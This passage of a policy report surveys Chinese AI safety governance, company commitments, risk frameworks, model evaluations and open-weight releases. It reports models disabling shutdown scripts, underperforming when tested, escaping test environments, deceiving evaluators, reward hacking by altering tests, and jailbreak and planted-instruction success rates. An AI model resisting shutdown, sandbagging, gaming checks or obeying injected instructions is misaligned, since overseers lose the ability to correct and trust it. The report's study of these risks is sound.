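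A general AI law could fill these gaps. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's more recent plans are vaguer, and Concordia AI concluded that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. Two groups of legal scholars have written drafts, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one around the China University of Political Science and Law. The second group argued in early 2026 that a legal framework should include technical safety standards for frontier AI and accountability for extreme risks, according to AI Safety in China.

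Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy's group, went further in an essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025. Zhou argued that the State Council should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Writing those conditions into law would be an improvement because developers would know beforehand what level of danger leads to a suspension, although Beijing hardly needs a statute to stop a company, as it showed with Ant Group. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

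Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have proposed a permanent centre to assess open-source models and sort them by how capable they are and how widely they might spread. They think such models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. Experts were still producing draft AI laws in October 2026, and none of the drafts has legal force.

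### Three frameworks in three years

The fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee published the first version on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project. The second version followed a year later, and the third came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that research institutes and companies helped write the third version under the CAC's guidance. All three versions sort risks into types and recommend technical and administrative countermeasures.

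On loss of control, the texts have moved from speculation to reported incidents. Version 1.0 treated it as a future risk, in which AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. China Daily reported that Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle. An appendix called for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and Sheehan and Singer highlighted the recommendation of "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

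TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, or deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. Others broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework lists deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities among the ways a model's behaviour can depart from expectations. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether it will develop beyond their ability to predict and control it.

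These are the same examples that worry Western safety researchers, so "loss of control" in Chinese guidance can no longer plausibly mean only malfunction or political disobedience. But TC260 describes models that break rules to finish a task, and does not say that they have goals of their own. TC260 is also a technical committee that does not speak for the Politburo, so its guidance doesn't resolve the doubts Rebecca Arcesati raised in DigiChina about what China's leaders believe.

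Version 1.0 of the Framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 went into more detail, and Sheehan and Singer called it perhaps the Chinese government's fullest acknowledgement that modern models inevitably learn information with both civilian and military uses during training. TC260 feared that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it composes an answer. One of its countermeasures was to keep sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. That is sensible, and the IDAIS scientists later asked for something similar for biology, but it doesn't prevent a model from retrieving such material after training.

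In version 3.0, TC260 calls for research into agreed norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), and for prompt measures against dangers to human survival. Shortly before, the CAC had warned about loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, according to the 10 September issue of AI Safety in China. The regulator's warning came with no rule, but it lends some support to Julian Gewirtz's suggestion that Chinese assumptions about AI and weapons might be changing.

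The treatment of open-weight models has changed most. Version 1.0 dealt with flaws that pass from a foundation model, a general model on which others build, to everything made from it. Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that such models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but its only countermeasure was to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Version 3.0 identifies the central difficulty, that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone and are hard for outsiders to audit. An interviewer on state television said the new text also names prohibited acts in downloading and using open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*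 (2026).

### Who has to follow the Framework?

Nobody enforces the Framework, at least directly. But Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may use when they oversee companies. China Daily published the remarks in English in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A company that ignores the Framework may therefore have more trouble with the CAC, although the Framework gives the CAC no new power to fine it.

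The drafters want companies to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to retirement. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped produce the text, described three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre of the CAC, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and of the strength of models' safeguards. If officials cannot yet run these tests routinely, they are surely further from testing whether a model would deceive its operators.

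Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary. They expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The labelling rules support that prediction. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and the mandatory labelling standard was in force by the following September. But two years after version 1.0, China has not issued a mandatory standard on weapons knowledge or loss of control.

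TC260 publishes each version in English as well as Chinese, but Sheehan and Singer concluded that it wrote version 2.0, including the warnings about catastrophic risk, mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released that version during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, and the previous version had already led to Chinese standards. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to version 2.0, so at least some large developers knew what it contained. TC260 also presented version 3.0 at Cybersecurity Week.

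### Standards for agents

TC260 set up its AI safety working group, which Zhou Bowen chairs, in March 2026. Before then, the committee handled AI safety mainly in a group that also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing. One task of the new group is to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. The existing plan dates from January 2025 and implements version 1.0. AI Safety in China (2025) reported that plans for technical standards already included frontier risks at that time.

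The group's priorities for 2026 are more ordinary. They cover agents, personal data, grading AI applications by risk, how organisations manage security, human-like chatbots and safeguards. None is specifically about weapons or catastrophic misuse, although standards for agents and safeguards could address part of the problem.

The work has gone furthest on agents. TC260 has drafted a guide to using OpenClaw that covers everything from installation to removal, and a national standard on agent security is in preparation. The committee also published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats in how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. According to Concordia AI, the report mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

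Cybersecurity rules are probably the most likely way for precautions against loss of control to become compulsory in China, if they ever do. A regulator worried only about hackers has good reason to require limits on what an agent may do, and the same limits help if the agent goes wrong on its own. They would do much less against a model that can get around them, which is the case TC260 describes in version 3.0.

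### Official bodies that rank the danger lower

In a November 2025 report, the think tank CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Dangers that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots get a medium priority because they are likely but less harmful. Loss of control of human-level AI gets a medium-to-low priority, although CAICT considered it extremely severe. The report recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

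CAICT disagreed with Yao and the other signatories about the timing of the danger, but it plainly did not dismiss it. The ranking still matters, because an agency that expects a danger later will test for other things first. CAICT's detailed results in the same report came from 15 open-source coding models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. The report did not discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance.

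CAICT's tests have a similar history. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. ChinAI found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The new benchmark of February 2026 included frontier risks again, but the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them.

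The central government's white paper on arms control, also from November 2025, was another disappointment for anyone looking for concern about AI and weapons. It described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention AI-driven risks. Concordia AI thought the government might simply have wanted to advertise a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. That is plausible, since Chinese government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. If so, the risks included in a policy document could depend on which diplomatic successes the government wants to publicise.

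Even in version 3.0 of the Framework, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation "the first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that mentions catastrophic risks. It also lists foreign export controls and the loss of chip supplies among the safety risks of AI. The Framework is good evidence that Chinese officials and their advisers recognise severe risks, but much weaker evidence that they would accept slower development to reduce them.

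### What regulators can punish

Chinese regulators can punish a company that launches an influential public chatbot without the required assessment and filing. They can also act if the company lets the chatbot produce banned content, fails to deal with users who break the law, or ignores the rules on labelling AI-generated content and on AI companions. Penalties under the 2023 measures include warnings, suspension of the service, and any penalties set by other laws. Ordinary criminal law applies to anyone who knowingly helps another person build a weapon or break into a computer.

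Among China's rules, the ethics review requirements come closest to a duty to consider severe risk. Since December 2023, anyone developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks has needed a second review by outside experts. The April 2026 measures deal specifically with AI research. A reviewer could raise the possibility of humans losing control of a system, but the rules set no capability level at which work must stop.

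The courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable only if they were at fault. The official commentary adds that developers owe more care the more autonomous their systems are, and that the standard is harsher for AI in physical machines such as robots. The Framework would have some indirect force if judges consulted it when deciding what a careful developer would have done, as they might. But damages are a poor deterrent against a catastrophe because the harm could far exceed what any company can pay.

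No AI rule in force specifically requires a Chinese developer to test a model for CBRN or cyberattack capabilities, to check whether it would evade human control, or to delay its release if the results are bad. Claim 3 is therefore largely right about China's binding law, but it is wrong about the country's official guidance, which has named these dangers since 2024. If a company trained a model that could help someone make a pathogen and never tested it for that ability, regulators could punish the company for failing to file its chatbot or include a required label, but not for skipping the test.

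## What have Chinese developers promised and done?

No Chinese rule requires tests for catastrophic risks, so companies choose whether to run them. Several have promised to run tests of roughly this kind. The promises are weak evidence on claim 4, that Chinese developers would do no serious safety work, but outsiders can hold the companies to them.

### Two sets of promises

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised "not to develop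 or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, part of the government academy CAICT, released a set of safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers, these commitments closely mirrored the Seoul ones. That is fair as far as topics go, since both sets cover internal responsibility for safety, testing, security and transparency. But the Chinese commitments leave out the most demanding Seoul promise, which is to withhold a model if its danger stays above a stated level.

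The two sets of commitments also differ on testing and disclosure. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess severe risks before release and to consider the findings of outside evaluators. The Chinese signatories agreed to red-team their models, but Alex Colville pointed out that this can mean testing answers about Taiwan as easily as answers about pathogens. The Seoul signatories may withhold commercially sensitive details, but they had to publish a framework by a fixed date, so anyone can see which companies missed it. The Chinese commitments favour transparency but set no such deadline.

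Neither set of promises includes a penalty. Chinese companies may find theirs slightly harder to ignore, because CAICT works under the industry ministry and also tests their models, but any such pressure is informal.

The Chinese commitments have changed little since. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, companies reaffirmed them under the name CnAISDA, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers. DeepSeek did not sign this version. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on AI agent safety organised by the Alliance, according to AI Safety in China.

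The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Twelve companies published one after the Seoul summit, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the twelve developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is Chinese. Z.ai and the French company Mistral both signed at Seoul, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

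### A framework with red lines

The most detailed Chinese counterpart to these documents comes from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which was the basis for their tests of 18 leading models. The tests covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks;
- biological and chemical risks;
- persuasion and manipulation;
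- AI research that a system carries out on its own without adequate control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

For each area, evaluators consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. They then compare the model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, so its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. If the model is between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it and how. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

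None of the 18 models crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The 18 models are now well out of date. The laboratory updated its analysis in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which adds ways to reduce the risks from both attackers and systems that escape control.

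The framework is some of the best evidence that Chinese institutions mean more than censorship when they talk about AI safety. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* noted that the laboratory's tests did not count releasing politically sensitive information as a safety risk. It also noted that the research paper was in English, while the CAC's own tests remain partly political.

The Shanghai framework's lines are only useful if someone who controls a release respects them. METR describes Western policies that also set conditions for halting development. Each company writes its own policy, so the policy at least addresses the people who decide whether to release the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory has no say over what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases, and by June 2026 neither company had published a framework of its own.

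### How Chinese companies score

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the broadest comparison of Chinese and Western developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades in the four areas most relevant to claim 4.

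| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| **Z.ai** | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
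| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies (in bold) score well below the three American leaders but above Mistral, and Z.ai and Alibaba also score above Elon Musk's xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba get better grades still for current harms, where they beat Meta. Those grades depend partly on how models perform in standard safety tests. Reviewers thought Alibaba's test results were stronger than expected and praised it for disclosing how its models tend to misbehave. They also credited Z.ai with some preparation for incidents and for threats from models it uses internally.

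Risk assessment is the area closest to claim 4, because it covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks before release. All three Chinese companies failed in this area, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. The leading companies also had serious gaps. No company ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person cause harm, and almost none obtained a truly independent review of its own tests.

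The reviewers also harshly criticized how Chinese companies handle the long-term danger. They attributed the companies' ratings mostly to Chinese regulation and little to the companies' own leadership, and called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". That criticism is justified, since a company that does only what Chinese law requires won't test for catastrophic risks.

The grades probably underrate Chinese companies somewhat. The Future of Life Institute relied mostly on public documents and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also sent each company a questionnaire, which Z.ai answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, nor did xAI or Mistral. The institute tried to reduce bias by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation.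 But it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, so its low opinion of the whole industry is unsurprising. Its evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before Chinese companies took several of their most notable steps.

According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company that copied the latest Western frameworks might therefore promise less than Zhipu did at Seoul.

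### What tests of the models found

Tests of the models depend less on what companies disclose. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform repeatedly tests models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It combines a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards into a risk index, where a higher number is worse.

Its early results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, showed that the highest risk index recorded had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemistry. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family spiked early and then improved. The Chinese companies had probably worked on their safeguards,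 since three of them were unlikely to have improved by luck at once.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are compatible, because a model may refuse more dangerous requests than its predecessor and still be riskier if it has become much better at the harmful tasks it doesn't refuse. But the August figures accompanied a new version of the platform, so a change in the tests may account for part of the rise.

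The split also makes commercial sense. A company whose chatbot helps a criminal faces bad publicity and perhaps scrutiny from the regulator, while a model that deceives its evaluators causes the company no such trouble until something goes wrong.

CAICT's tests are closer to the Chinese state, and they have exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. In 2025 CAICT published ratings for 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, ChinAI reported. Almost a tenth of the models' answers to requests for attack code could have done real harm without any changes. When testers used more sophisticated prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time, and resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes, according to Concordia AI. In another CAICT test, one Chinese reasoning model's rate of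 harmful answers tripled under attack.

CAICT's first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is worrying because an agent can do damage through its actions even when the text it produces is harmless. The results also fit CAICT's own account of how tests differ: Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

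Companies register for CAICT's tests voluntarily and can earn a certificate. CAICT publishes most results without naming the models. It reported that one model became three times as harmful under attack, for example, but customers can't tell which one to avoid. More companies probably take part because the results are anonymous, but anonymity also removes much of the pressure to improve.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it ran on its own computers. The center found that when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on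 the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

The US government had an obvious interest in the result, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The testers also counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which is unrelated to mass casualties. But the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large for bias to explain, and CAICT, which has no reason to embarrass Chinese companies, had also found weak defences. The American figures are for models from 2025, however, and DeepSeek has since replaced its own.

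### What companies have started to do

DeepSeek began to disclose more at about the same time. Its paper in *Nature* on its R1 model, also from September 2025, included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that a separate risk-control system made the service much safer. It acknowledged that attackers could get around the model's safeguards. People who run R1 themselves do not get the risk-control system, so the moderate rating applies to them unless they build their own.

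A year later DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings, and the two companies agreed the fee in advance so that it would not depend on the findings. These are good terms, since a company that wanted only a favorable result would have kept a veto rather than risk public embarrassment.

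The arrangement also has limits. Concordia AI sells advice on AI safety, so it has some interest in keeping companies willing to hire it. DeepSeek usually puts release dates in the names of updated models. If "0813" means 13 August, the model had been out for more than three months when Concordia AI published the assessment on 26 November. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable models, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind, though an evaluation done for that reason can still find real problems.

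DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking by AI agents, as AI Safety in China reported in October 2026. Developers train agents by rewarding them for success at a task, but an agent sometimes learns to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a programming agent might alter the tests that check its code instead of fixing the fault. Reward hacking is bad for business, because customers want working code, and it is also a small version of the loss-of-control problem.

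ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made the largest organisational change. In October 2026 its AI research arm, Seed, set up a department for alignment and preparedness, which the state-backed newspaper The Paper called the first separate department of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. The department's job includes preventing risks from models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and reducing misuse and unintended behaviour, according to an internal email described in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). ByteDance also wants the department to work with outside evaluators.

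ByteDance's Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, and promised them computing power comparable to that of the teams that build its frontier models. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) called the announcement a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. Ten posts are not many for a company of ByteDance's size. The promise of computing power is more impressive, because keeping it would mean using chips for safety experiments that could otherwise train the next model.

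In August, ByteDance had reportedly created another department with "safety" in its name, under a former TikTok executive, but this should not count as a second safety effort. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a department that grew out of a data team and mostly finds, cleans and generates training data.

AI Safety in China reported in late October that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had taken the narrower step of restricting their use for cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are a present danger that Chinese regulators already worry about, so such restrictions are little evidence of what Moonshot thinks about loss of control.

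### Less worried, poorer or more secretive?

Chinese companies could be doing less because their leaders care less or because the companies have less money and computing power to spare, or they could be doing more than they disclose.

There is some evidence that leaders of Chinese AI companies are concerned about safety. According to Tsinghua CISS, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have recently spoken in public about AGI and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence whether they come from Chinese or Western executives. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

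A shortage of resources could plausibly explain the start-ups' record on safety. DeepSeek and Z.ai have far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, and every Chinese developer has to work around American chip controls. But a shortage is a poor explanation for ByteDance and Alibaba, which could have paid for ten safety researchers years ago. Some safety measures also need few resources. Z.ai could have written the framework it promised at Seoul with a few employees and no chips.

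Matt Sheehan's explanation is that compulsory content checks use up effort Chinese companies might otherwise spend on voluntary tests, and this applies to rich companies as well as poor ones. According to ChinAI, the law professor Zhang Linghan explained that for frontier models China relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

Secrecy certainly explains some of the gap. CAICT knows which models did badly and doesn't publish their names, and Chinese companies may run internal tests that no foreign reviewer hears about. But secrecy can't explain the American results or the early spikes in Concordia AI's index, because those testers measured the models directly. At least until 2025, many Chinese models had weaker safeguards than the best American ones.

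Nationality is still a poor guide to how a company will behave. The larger divide separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from nearly every other developer, including xAI and Mistral, which face neither Chinese censorship rules nor American chip controls. Thorbecke judges in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. The steps DeepSeek and ByteDance took in the autumn of 2026 support that view and make claim 4 false as a statement about all Chinese developers. The claim still fairly describes some of them, and it fairly described more of them in 2023, when people first made it.

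## What do open-weight releases show about developers' concern?

Through the summer of 2026, Chinese laboratories kept publishing the weights of their strongest models, including some that could carry out much of a cyberattack on their own. Many sceptics think this outweighs anything DeepSeek and ByteDance did about safety that autumn, because a developer who feared a catastrophe would surely not give everyone the model. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote in July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a model as capable as Moonshot's Kimi K3 to be released with open weights (cited in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

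### What publishing the weights gives away

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, and close the accounts of people who abuse it. It can also fix a flaw for all users at once. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can weaken them by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, warned that some of its refusal figures reflected the hosting company's safeguards as well as the model's own behavior.

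Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. Once people have altered the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The weights themselves can be controlled only before they are uploaded.

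How much an open-weight release matters depends on the danger the model poses. If it is good at finding security holes in software, defenders can also use it to find and permanently fix them, but there is no similar fix for a model that helps people grow pathogens.

Open weights also have some safety benefits. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, points out that testing a model costs far less than training one, so publishing the weights lets many more researchers and governments look for faults. But they can't fix the copies that other people have already downloaded.

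### The releases of 2026

DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 on 16 June. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* lists the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving foreigners access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The two approaches differed sharply, although the best American models were also much stronger than GLM-5.2.

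Kimi K3 is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that Chinese developers are careful. Moonshot launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as an online service on 16 July and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking abilities. In results published on 23 July, CAISI (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks.

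One test measured how far a model could get towards turning 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, K3 to step 17 and the leading American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks would usually be harder.

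K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the evaluation does not show that those models would have refused. It also did not cover biological or chemical weapons. But it was a public warning from two governments, and Moonshot uploaded the full weights four days later, a day ahead of schedule. The limits on cyberattacks that Moonshot introduced in the autumn can have little effect on copies downloaded in July.

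Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute warned that defenders had only a short time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities might become available without the safeguards that closed models have. Anzen found that K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it launched in August. The company reported that the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks for additional safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests. OpenAI and Anthropic,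 by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting such flaws, with no end date for the restriction.

The two-week delay was not much of a sacrifice, and customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service during it. Still, a Chinese company publicly delayed a release for safety reasons, which is the kind of evidence needed for claim 4. The delay makes most sense as a defense against cyberattacks, because partners with early access can find and fix some flaws before attackers get the weights.

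### Reasons to publish

Several motives besides indifference to the danger would explain all these releases, and Chinese companies have been fairly open about some of those other motives.

One reason Chinese developers publish their models' weights is a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang also report that the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion. A start-up with few chips struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, and Moonshot and Alibaba now ask such hosts for a share of the revenue.

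Publishing a model's weights also attracts attention, which brings investors, staff and customers. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, told ChinaTalk that its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek's R1 showed them that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn money from related services. Li added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's online service, so an open model was the only way into that market. The strategy has worked very well for Alibaba. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of its Qwen models.

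The companies that keep models closed are the best evidence for these commercial explanations. ByteDance, which is rich, does not publish its Doubao models. Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then resumed publishing with Qwen 3.8. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits DigiChina, wrote in Tech Policy Press that business was the most likely reason for withholding that version of Qwen 3.6. Fear of catastrophe is an unlikely explanation because Alibaba reversed course within a few months.

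The state also encourages openness, and not only through Xi's speeches. Open weights let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to a model. They also let banks, ministries and the armed forces run it offline on secret data, with no supplier who could cut them off. Openness has a diplomatic benefit too. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them, and calls this "using technology to carry rules". At the World AI Conference in July, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressured them to close their models.

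Finally, a developer may take the risk of catastrophe seriously but believe its current models are too weak to cause one. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little. Most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, the engineer said, and the United States has the computing power but already has better models. Several Chinese experts told Webster that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months, so a disaster caused by advanced AI would probably happen in America first and give China time to react.

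These arguments are reasonable for China's own security but less convincing for everyone else's. A criminal gang that couldn't threaten a country could still ruin a hospital by running an open model on rented computers. A six-month lag also gives less protection each year if frontier models become dangerous, because open models reach the same level six months later.

### How much should a release change anyone's mind?

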